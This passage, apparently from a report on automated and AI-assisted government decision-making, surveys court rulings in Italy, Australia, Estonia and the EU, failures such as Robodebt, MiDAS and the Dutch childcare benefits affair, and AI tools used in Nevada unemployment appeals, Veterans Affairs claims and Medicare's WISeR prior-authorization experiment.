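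Eight months later, the same court, the Council of State, took a broader view of automation (judgment 8472). It rejected the lower court's ruling that an algorithm could not replace an official's own assessment, and saw no reason in principle to limit automation to decisions without discretion. It doubted that the distinction was still useful, since officials who apply a strict rule must also verify facts and check the result against the law's purpose. The ministry still lost, because nobody could understand how its algorithm had assigned the posts.

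The December judgment drew on European data protection law to set three conditions. People must be able to learn that an automated process exists and understand its logic. A human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. The algorithm must not discriminate.

The first judgment is hard to reconcile with the English rule. The Italian court required software to have a definite answer for every case, but an English court could call that a fetter because it leaves no room for an applicant with something new to say. The second judgment reduces the conflict by requiring a human who can reject the result. Neither judgment deals with a system that weighs circumstances its designers never considered, because the teacher software only matched rankings, preferences and vacancies.

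### Australia on whether a decision needs a mind

In December 2014, the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter offering to accept about A$839,000, a sum it described as including interest, by the end of January. He paid, but the office later told him that he still owed interest. An officer had generated the letter by typing information into a template system and had not intended it as a waiver. Pintarich argued that the letter was a decision to waive the interest and that the office had to honour it.

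In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court of Australia ruled against the taxpayer. They held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. They found that nobody had reached the conclusion expressed in the tax office's letter to him.

Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that agencies were already making complex decisions without human thought, and he considered it wrong to tie the legal meaning of "decision" to how people had worked in the past. He also objected that an agency could disown a letter that looked exactly like a decision merely by showing that the official had meant something else.

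The dissent seems more convincing as a rule for automated government. On the majority's view, fully automatic decisions need a statute that gives them legal effect. Many Australian statutes do this, but without one, an applicant might be unable to rely on a machine's approval and might struggle to challenge its refusal, because there would be no decision to review. The Austrian test from 1987 avoids this problem because it depends on whether an authority had a determining influence on the result.

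### Estonia's forest permits

Estonia's Supreme Court has ruled on software that issued permits in cases where the law required discretion. Forest owners there notify the Environmental Board before felling trees, and the board's registration of the notification serves as a permit. The board issues tens of thousands of these permits a year. Pilving writes in *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law* that an automated "expert system" could issue one within seconds.

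In May 2021 the Environmental Board permitted felling on 8.5 hectares near Päraküla, including clear-cutting on 4.4 hectares. The Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board* reports ten notifications, while ERR News' *Estonia's top court* reports a dispute over four clear-cutting permits. The land was in a core area of the green network, a planning category that protects connected habitats. A local association sued, arguing that 20 endangered bird species lived there and that nobody had assessed how felling would affect them. Its law firm, RASK, also wanted the courts to decide whether registration by an automated system could be a legitimate use of discretion.

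Pilving explains that the municipality's local plan set no specific conditions for protecting the green network in this area, so the board had to use its discretion to decide what protection was needed. But nobody had programmed the system to consider the network's requirements. In effect, it treated the lack of specific conditions as permission to fell trees.

The Tallinn Administrative Court and the Circuit Court both dismissed the association's claims. On 28 September 2023, in case 3-21-979, the Supreme Court (Riigikohus) reversed both rulings and declared the permits unlawful. The court's digest, *Riigikohtu praktika ülevaade* (2023), gives the main reasons. Before registering a notification in the green network, the board must check whether the felling, together with other effects, would leave the network functioning and connected. The board may not ignore the habitats even if the local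 plan pays them too little attention. An authority that uses an information system is responsible for the lawfulness of its decisions and must ensure that the data are correct, complete and current and that the system follows every applicable legal rule.

The board had also failed to tell the public about the notifications before it issued the permits. The court considered it sufficient to publish them in the information system and allow a week or ten days for objections. Wherever such notice is required, this wait largely removes the benefit of software that can decide within seconds. But the court did not ban felling in the green network or require the board to assess the effect of each felling on the climate.

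Reports of the ruling differ slightly on when a human must take part. According to ERR News, the court required human involvement if the available technology cannot meet the legal requirements. According to Pilving's summary, authorities may automate standard discretionary decisions but must leave complex or atypical ones to an official. Under the first version, better technology could steadily reduce the official's share, while the second reserves some cases for people however capable the system becomes. *A Kratt as an Administrative Body*, an earlier article that Pilving co-wrote, falls somewhere between the two. It argued that humans should bear the weight of complex decisions "at least until much more powerful artificial intelligence is developed".

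Both versions depend on the system identifying which cases it should not decide. The Tallinn Administrative Court had seen this risk in two other forest cases in December 2022. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, in the Estonian part of Zußner and Wang's *Case 2* (2026), reports that the court found that the software exercised no discretion, since it only checked notifications against the law and referred problematic ones to an official. The court added that it would have ruled for the complainants if they had shown that the system failed to identify a case it should have referred. The Päraküla permits revealed a failure of this kind nine months later. The system could not refer a case because of the green network's needs if it had not been set up to consider them.

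An AI agent might have done better, since it could have read the plan and noticed that the plan set no conditions for the network. It would then have had to decide how much felling the habitats could bear or refer the question to a human official. Only a referral would clearly satisfy the ruling as Pilving describes it. Estonia's 2026 statute is stricter in one respect, because it requires a special law before an authority may automate even a standard discretionary decision.

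Later rulings show how the judgment changed practice. *Raielubade andmise vaidlused kohtupraktikas 2024. aastal* (Vaarmari and Palts, 2024), a review of felling disputes in 2024, describes a February decision in which the Tallinn appeal court overturned a 2022 ruling that had favoured the board. The local plans again contained only general statements about the green network, and the board had registered the notifications without investigating or weighing anything. In November, however, the same court let a permit stand because small-scale sanitary felling posed no environmental danger.

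In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that authorities must hear people before making a decision, not after it. It rejected the view of the board and the climate ministry that a new ten-day wait between permit and felling would satisfy the duty to involve the public. The case concerned a person who feared that felling would remove a buffer against noise and dust from a planned mine. The court found that the board should have heard this person, but left the permit in force because the omission could not have affected the outcome. It also held that the board must give reasons when it rejects weighty objections, even if skipping them would save administrative costs.

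Software can also keep a case from reaching anyone who could decide it. Pilving describes a man named Tammer who tried to renew his weapons permit through a police portal, which refused his application because it lacked a psychiatrist's certificate. He could not get the certificate before the deadline because waiting times were too long. The Supreme Court excused his lateness because authorities must accept incomplete applications and set a date for completing them. The majority did not consider the portal's design unlawful, but a dissenting opinion concluded that portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them. The dissent's approach offers better protection, since most people whom a portal turns away will never go to court. If the city's online form rejected any claim filed after 30 days, no one would read about the death of Ana's father.

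### When a score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled mainly on systems that produce results for someone else to use. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it examined French rules on the automated analysis of communications data to detect terrorist threats. Because such analysis makes errors, the court required a human to re-examine each result individually before the authorities take any measure that adversely affects a person, but not when the result is favourable.

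The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received a poor credit score for her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose the weight of each factor, which it regarded as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

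The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender could say it had not calculated the score, while the agency, which had the relevant information, could say it had not made the decision.

The reasoning also applies to public authorities. If officials nearly always sign what an agent recommends, its recommendation to refuse Ana's late claim could count as the decision, and the city would need the legal authorisation that Article 22 requires. The court left national judges to determine how strongly a particular lender relied on the score.

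In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided what explanation people can demand of an automated decision (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after a credit agency assessed her automatically. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The agency could instead show her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

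If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law may not create a general exemption from disclosure for such information.

Using fixed code, the city could tell Ana that she would have met the income condition without the €90 in travel expenses. If an agent made a similar statement about her father's death, the city would have to test it on an altered file before relying on it.

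### Decisions written by AI

Courts have so far ruled on few administrative decisions written by a language model, partly because applicants rarely know that a model was involved. A British tribunal considered this problem in *Elsbury v Information Commissioner* (2025). Tom Elsbury, a tax adviser, had asked the tax authority, HMRC, whether staff who examined claims for research tax relief used generative AI. HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it, and later would neither confirm nor deny that it held any. The Information Commissioner accepted HMRC's later position, but the tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information. The tribunal thought that continued secrecy would reinforce taxpayers' suspicion that officials were using AI, perhaps without authorisation. The ruling did not establish whether HMRC used AI or whether doing so would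 be lawful.

*Case 2* by Zußner and Wang gives some indication of how courts might rule on the substance. Lawyers from several jurisdictions consider a hypothetical case in which Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority refuses the licence, saying only that it would be contrary to the public interest.

The Austrian, Chinese and EU contributors all consider these reasons inadequate, and none thinks the authority could fix them by supplying human-written reasons in court. An Austrian administrative court would decide the application itself, whereas EU judges would probably annul the refusal. In China, Ms Tramp could also demand a new decision with human involvement. The Austrian contributor adds that she needs to know which factors led to the refusal, so adequate reasons do not require access to the source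 code. These are academics' predictions, but they follow fairly directly from rules that courts already apply to human officials.

### What the courts agree on and where they split

Courts broadly agree that using software does not exempt an authority from review. The authority must answer for the data and the rules, and the person affected must be able to understand the result well enough to contest it. Courts also let authorities settle general questions in advance, although most expect them to allow exceptions for people whom the general answer does not fit. *Pintarich* is the main exception on responsibility, because the court let the tax office disown what its own system had sent.

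Courts disagree mainly about discretion. The Italian court's second judgment and the Estonian ruling let software make at least some discretionary decisions, while the English rule still requires someone with the legal power to consider an exception. Courts also disagree about whether a decision requires human thought. The Australian majority required a mental process, but the Estonian Supreme Court treats an automated permit like any other administrative act. The EU's court can treat a decision as automated even when a human gives the final answer.

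Courts that require human involvement also differ on when it must occur. In Estonia an official must handle atypical cases, while in France someone must consider more than the algorithm's output when a person appeals. *La Quadrature du Net* requires a non-automated check before any adverse measure, which would protect people who never appeal and whose cases look typical. This check is the most expensive of these approaches if refusals are common, and it works only if the reviewer is willing to change the result.

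## What happened in agencies that automated decisions

Courts see only the decisions that somebody challenges. A public inquiry can examine a whole programme, because it can compel ministers and software designers to testify and can read officials' emails about whether the programme was lawful. Auditors can repeat a sample of decisions and count the errors. A freedom-of-information lawsuit can reveal what an agency told its contractors in private.

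These sources over-represent failure, because governments open inquiries after scandals and campaigners sue for the records of programmes they already distrust. A pension system that has paid the right amounts for twenty years is unlikely to prompt an inquiry. Inquiries and released records are therefore good evidence of how automation goes wrong, but not of how often.

### Robodebt and averaged income

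Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services designed it to go back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a government agency's overview of the later inquiry. The scheme compared the income recipients had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the employers' figures were totals for longer periods.

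When the figures disagreed, the recipient had to explain the difference online, according to a passage of the inquiry's report that Self-Employed Australia quotes. When a recipient did not respond, gave details that did not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the period under review, according to a longer extract on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). That period was often the employment period the employer had indicated.

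An invented example with simplified rates shows how this creates a false debt. A benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. Mia earns A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her employer reports that she was employed for the whole year.

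| While Mia received the benefit | True figures | Averaged figures |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 (13,000 / 26) |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$175 (half of 350) |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$425 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$2,275 |

Mia owes nothing, and the program made no arithmetic mistake. It would have found no debt if her employer had entered the six months she actually worked.

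The main fault was therefore a wrong rule. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging assumed steady earnings throughout the year. People without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He found the method completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

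Robodebt also replaced a judgment about evidence with a rule. An official who notices a discrepancy has to decide what probably explains it, but the scheme treated an unanswered letter as a reason to accept the averaged income figure. Many people had not answered because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Some files had markers that were supposed to exclude vulnerable people from the scheme or get them more help, but these markers often lapsed.

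Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Sheehy and Ng, in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, put the number of people with incorrect or inflated debts at over 450,000. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, the scheme continued even though a tribunal rejected its use of income averaging in numerous cases. Caputo hopes that one ruling can repair an algorithm for everybody, but this requires the agency to apply the ruling beyond the case it lost.

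The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his July 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

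Compensation has taken much longer. By the time a court approved a further settlement in June 2026, Robodebt had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that in September the government was preparing a law to exempt the payments to about 125,000 people from tax and income tests. Without the income-test exemption, a benefit office could count the compensation as income and cut the recipient's benefit.

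### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. When an employer's records did not match a claimant's, the system sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, including one asking whether they had intentionally given false information. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the file. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

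Accused claimants had to repay the benefit and could also owe a penalty of four times the amount. The state collected these sums from wages and tax refunds, so some people first learned of the accusation when the state took the money.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in 2017. The system had made 40,195 findings alone, and about 34,000 (85%) were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and about 9,900 (44%) of those were wrong. Some human involvement was therefore not enough to make the findings reliable. The lower error rate does not prove that staff prevented half of the errors, because they may have handled different kinds of case.

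MiDAS had the same arithmetical fault as Robodebt. It could spread an employer's quarterly figure over all the weeks of the quarter, so a claimant appeared to have earned money in weeks without work. The more serious fault was that its designers had replaced a judgment about intent with a ten-day deadline for answering a questionnaire. Fraud depends on what a person knew and meant, and an unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of either.

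Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and repaid about $21 million. The state legislature then barred it from finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy, so an employee now has to examine the facts. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for being denied due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

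### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. For years it reclaimed the whole allowance when parents could not prove they had paid their full share. Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000 a year and the allowance covered €9,000. If the parents paid only €800 of their €1,000 share, they had to repay the full €9,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it reversed its position.

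From 2013 the office used a model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the office had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked high-scoring applications received no information about why the model had selected those applications.

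The office also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used a childcare agency it suspected of fraud. For a time it inferred from the size of a parent's debt that the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, which ruled out an affordable repayment plan. As in Michigan, the office relied on a sum of money instead of judging the person's state of mind.

A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020 and blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office and ministers. The cabinet resigned the following month. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each of whom is entitled to at least €30,000.

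| Possible fault | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Averages replaced fortnightly income | Quarterly pay spread over weeks without work | A small shortfall cost the whole allowance |
| Judgment treated as a rule | Silence counted as acceptance of the average | Silence counted as evidence of fraud | A large debt counted as evidence of gross negligence |
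| Risk score | Not needed, since mismatched data triggered the debt | Not the main fault | Nationality affected who was checked |
| Missing human review | Yes, for many debts | Yes, for most fraud findings | No, but officials applied the same harsh reading |

Officials made many of the worst decisions in the Dutch case, and judges upheld them, though the case is often cited as a failure of algorithms. A fairer risk score would have spread the checks more evenly among parents, but those who failed a check would still have lost their entire childcare benefit over a few hundred euros.

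Sheehy and Ng propose a "Golden Rule" under which a machine may approve a claim but a human must review every refusal. They also want applicants whose claims have failed to get an advocate by default. Human review would have helped Mia only if the reviewer had been free to reject averaging and had time to ask for her payslips. An advocate might have helped more, because someone who argued hundreds of these cases would soon have noticed the same mistake in all of them.

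### Automatic tax refunds

Since 2017, Austria has sent some people their tax refunds without an application. Employers withhold tax each month roughly as if an employee earned the same amount all year, so a student who works only in July and August usually pays too much. If she has only employment income, is owed money and has not filed a return by the end of the following June, the tax office can calculate the refund from her employer's figures and pay it.

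The calculation uses the same kind of data as Robodebt did. It works in Austria because income tax depends on income over the whole year, which employers report. Australian benefits depended on income in each fortnight, which the employer's annual total did not show. Whether a condition is safe to code therefore depends partly on whether the available record measures what the law refers to.

The Austrian design also limits the harm from mistakes. The automatic assessment only pays money out, and anyone who disagrees with it can replace the result by filing an ordinary return within five years. The assessment leaves out deductions that only the taxpayer could report, so some people probably accept less than they could have claimed. Because they are unlikely to notice or complain, the absence of a scandal doesn't prove that every refund is right, though it does show that the system has done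 no harm on the scale of Robodebt.

### How eCAT structures an examiner's reasoning

Software can also influence decisions that a human makes. American disability examiners must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when they first decide a claim. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, explains that eCAT takes examiners through the five steps of the disability regulation in a series of screens and required fields. The software determines the order in which they consider evidence and the options they see at each stage. It then turns their answers into a standardised explanation, which becomes the agency's official reasons and part of the record that a court reads.

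Talbert argues that a design of this kind can amount to an unpublished rule, adopted without the notice and comment that a binding rule usually needs. If the software offers no way to record a lawful line of reasoning, examiners will not use it, and a judge reading the record will not be able to tell that it was available. Examiners also cannot make an exception for an unusual claimant, because the restriction was in place before anyone opened the file.

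His main example is a change in version 9.0 of eCAT that stopped examiners from inadvertently using Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The rule is part of the grid that the Supreme Court upheld in Campbell's case, and it covers people who can still do heavy work, most of whom do not qualify as disabled. The agency did not change the regulation itself.

The example is weaker than the argument it supports. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was preventing a mistake, and the block may well have protected some claimants from a wrongful refusal. Talbert does not say how many decisions it changed. His second example is stronger, as he acknowledges. The US immigration enforcement agency removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment software could make about detained people. He cites an estimate that this halved releases.

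Agencies can reply that the law exempts rules about their own procedure from public comment. Talbert accepts that most software changes do not need it. He would require it only where officials must use the system in decisions on legally protected interests, the design prevents lawful reasoning across many cases, and the system also produces the record that courts review. Even then, he asks agencies to disclose how the screens restrict the examiner, not to publish source code.

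This seems a reasonable limit, and disclosure would take little work. In an afternoon, a lawyer could compare the options on a screen with those in the regulation. The same comparison would be useful for an AI agent's instructions. If a city's instructions listed illness and official error as grounds for lateness but omitted bereavement, the agent's draft refusal of Ana's claim would probably not discuss her father's death, and the official reading it might not notice the gap.

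### Draft rulings in Nevada

The Nevada tool that Pasquale criticises drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* that the state's employment agency still had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals in 2024, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic. The agency had begun working with Google the previous September.

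Nevada's unemployment appeals still include a human hearing. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), hearings take place on Zoom, and the AI receives a transcript, compares it with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision. The state uses an existing model instead of training its own. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes a system that searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals and gives the results to the model. Supplying these results should reduce invented law, but the draft decision can still be wrong if the search misses the right provision or if earlier referees repeatedly made the same mistake.

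A referee employed by the state checks the draft and signs the ruling. If the referee disagrees with the draft, they revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that two state workers take part in the process and that the agency would start using the tool within weeks. The project's budget is $2.6 million.

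The contract with Google requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers, although the agency hopes for somewhat better. At 90%, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, and the referees would have to find them. During tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents. The agency's director says both faults have been fixed.

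The tool could make complicated appeals much faster to decide, but the simplest ones might take longer than before. The promised five minutes cover only the draft, and an agency spokesperson said human review could add 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. Without the tool, a ruling takes anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours.

A mistake the referee misses may be hard to correct. Pasquale cites experts who warn that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. He is mainly concerned about disputed facts and witnesses' credibility, where a faulty transcript or a misread document would do the most damage.

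The tool is now in use, according to Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant. In *Wrong answers, faster*, a critical piece in The Nevada Independent, he writes that claimants cannot opt out and that it is unclear whether anyone tells them about the AI. He also predicts that referees who often reject its drafts will come to look like bottlenecks. He offers no evidence from Nevada, and neither he nor the earlier news report gives an accuracy rate for live appeals. The agency could test his prediction with records it should already have, since it investigates each disagreement. If referees disagreed with 2% of drafts when 10% were wrong, that would be a bad sign, because they would be accepting most of the wrong drafts.

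### Claims processing at Veterans Affairs

Since 2021, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has used automated tools to collect evidence for some disability claims. When a veteran claims for hypertension, for example, the tools find blood pressure readings in the veteran's medical records. An employee then rates the disability and decides the claim.

Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace claims processors (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Democrats in Congress were worried about staffing levels. One of them, Nikki Budzinski, said some employees had reported that the claims technologies were producing incorrect information.

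Her statement is second-hand and does not show how common the errors are, but it does point to a real weakness of dividing the work this way. An employee can easily check a reading the software found, but has to search the whole record to discover one it missed. If staff numbers fall because the software has done the searching, fewer people will have time to look for missed readings.

### Medicare's prior-authorization experiment

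Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, has rarely required doctors to get approval before a treatment, except for patients in privately run plans. In January 2026 it began an experiment called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, in six states. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. A private company conducts the review in both cases, and Medicare invited the companies to use AI.

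The companies have to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, which is a judgment predicate. Medicare's regional contractors still formally pay or deny each claim, but they have to follow the company's finding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, a human clinician must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a rejected request, and a denied claim can go through the normal appeals process.

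WISeR therefore comes close to the Golden Rule of Sheehy and Ng, but it pays the reviewing companies a share of the spending they avert, which works against that rule. Under its *WISeR Payment Methodology*, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, adjusts each payment for the company's accuracy and timeliness. Low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to EFF, a digital rights group that sued the agency for its records.

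In a hypothetical case, a company denies a $10,000 treatment and is entitled to 10% of the savings. It earns $1,000, or $900 after the largest reduction for poor quality, and would have earned nothing by approving the treatment. It loses the payment if the patient wins on appeal, but that deters wrongful denials only when patients appeal.

The health department had described its announcement of the programme as mere guidance. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, disagreed. Its decision, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), concluded that the announcement was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The medical criteria had not changed, but the power to decide had passed to companies with new technology and a financial interest in savings, and this could change the outcome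 of claims. The decision concerns a different statute from the one Talbert relies on, but it supports his general point that a change in procedure can matter as much as a change in the criteria.

Released records show a poor start. The companies had to answer requests within 72 hours, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. EFF found that they missed this deadline for a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told the agency that it would approve every request until its software was finished. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.

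EFF published over 800 further pages of records on 27 October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*). Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters from these records in which the agency confronted four of the six companies between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Arizona's had sent no decision letters. The agency told Virtix that the company's denial patterns raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The New Jersey and Arizona companies replied that they had largely fixed the problems. Arizona's blamed a late start and technical faults that it said had not affected its medical reviews.

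These letters suggest that the agency was watching its contractors and was willing to threaten their pay. They do not show how many denials were wrong or what part the AI played in them. A high denial rate could mean either that a company was rejecting valid requests or that doctors were requesting treatments with little medical basis, the problem that led to these services being chosen.

The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises the best evidence on the pilot's effects, a study published in *JAMA*. Researchers compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country from two years before the launch to six months after it. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that Medicare had planned to include but left out showed no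 significant change, so the programme probably caused the decline.

For the injections, the effect shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned how to get requests approved, or the companies may have fixed their early faults. The study does not show whether patients lost useless treatments or ones they needed. It also does not isolate the effect of AI, because extra paperwork alone could have discouraged doctors. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, which found that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

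The programme is still running in early December 2026 and is due to continue until the end of 2031. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a spending bill that would cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme going expires on 11 December, which gives the programme's opponents another chance to stop it.

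### More applications and more pressure to automate

Nevada turned to AI because it had too many appeals, and AI may now be adding to backlogs elsewhere. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) studied cases where AI makes it so easy to apply, object or sue that an authority struggles to keep up with demand. They searched 12 countries and identified 2,288 public services that might be affected. They kept a case only if there was a plausible mechanism, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. That left 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions.

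In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write legally sophisticated text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half. Some German social courts attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI, and some submissions were more than 4,000 pages long.

The study cannot establish how common these surges are or how much of each one AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The selection of cases could also bias the findings in either direction. Officials may blame AI for growth that has other causes, but they may also not notice when applicants use AI to fill in a short form. In 69% of the cases, government officials attributed the change to AI, which is better evidence than press speculation but does not measure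 AI's effect.

Some of the new applicants were probably entitled to help all along and had been put off by the forms, so more applications are not necessarily a problem. But Schmitz and colleagues point out that some governments budget on the assumption that many eligible people will never apply. If those people now apply, faster processing will not be enough, because the authority will also need more money for benefits.

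Authorities responded with AI tools of their own in 21 cases (25%). Most of these tools handled a single step, such as sorting public comments or detecting forged medical certificates in Brazil. In 14 cases (17%), governments made applying harder. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Fees and similar barriers are quick to introduce, but they mostly deter people who are poor or bad with computers. Hiring staff or redesigning a service takes longer, so an authority that waits for a backlog before acting has few options besides these barriers.

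This pressure affects how an authority divides decisions, even if nobody changes the law. An official who receives three times as many letters, each twice as long, has six times as much text to read. She may well ask an agent for summaries and later for draft decisions, so a machine could end up judging good cause without the authority ever formally deciding to allow it. According to the study, the strain has been moderate so far, and none of its cases involved an authority handing a whole procedure over to AI.

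Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check which services are exposed to surges, connect the most vulnerable ones to digital identity systems and clarify which responses are lawful. They also see structured forms as a way to make surges fewer and less damaging. Such forms suit conditions like residence and income, which a register may already record. When the condition is good cause, they carry the same risk as the eCAT screens unless they include a text box. That box could be limited to two pages, which would still prevent a 4,000-page submission.

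## Tests of AI models applying legal rules with and without a formal check

Records of deployed systems seldom show how many decisions were right, because nobody knows the correct answer for most files. Researchers can instead measure a model's accuracy on cases they have already solved. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 also compare a model that applies the law on its own with one that uses a logic solver for part of the work.

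### From legal text to a checked result

In 1986 researchers translated the British Nationality Act by hand into a logic program that a computer could run on the facts of a case. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) treats this as the start of a forty-year effort to make legislation executable. Programmers still translate laws into code by hand, for example in Catala, a language for tax law that *OpenExempt* (2026) describes. The newer idea is to have a language model read the provision and draft the code.

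Usually, a model first divides a provision into conditions and writes each one as a logical formula, citing the clause it comes from. A model or an official then enters the facts of the case. The solver works out what follows from the formulas and the facts, and reports which clauses the result depends on. The model also has to identify terms that need judgment, such as "good cause", and leave them open. Other studies test this ability separately.

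For Ana's emergency-support claim, the translation might look like this, with invented section numbers.

| Clause | Legal text | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| § 2(1) | Lived in the city for six months before the emergency | Registration date + 6 months ≤ emergency date |
| § 2(2) | Income under €1,400 a month | Income < 1,400 |
| § 3(1) | Application within 30 days | Application date ≤ emergency date + 30 days |
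| § 3(2) | Unless the applicant had good cause | Good cause = true |
| § 1 | Right to support | § 2(1) AND § 2(2) AND (§ 3(1) OR § 3(2)) |

Ana's registration date of 1 October satisfies the residence condition. The income condition again depends on whether her travel money is counted, since the formula gives €1,360 without it and €1,450 with it. The solver calculates correctly in both cases, but its calculation does not show which reading of the law is right.

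Solvers usually prove a conclusion by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition that a statement follows from a text if the text and the denial of the statement cannot both be true. To test a refusal on income, the solver therefore assumes that Ana is eligible. Eligibility requires an income under €1,400, but the facts and the formula for income give €1,450. This contradicts the assumption, so the refusal follows.

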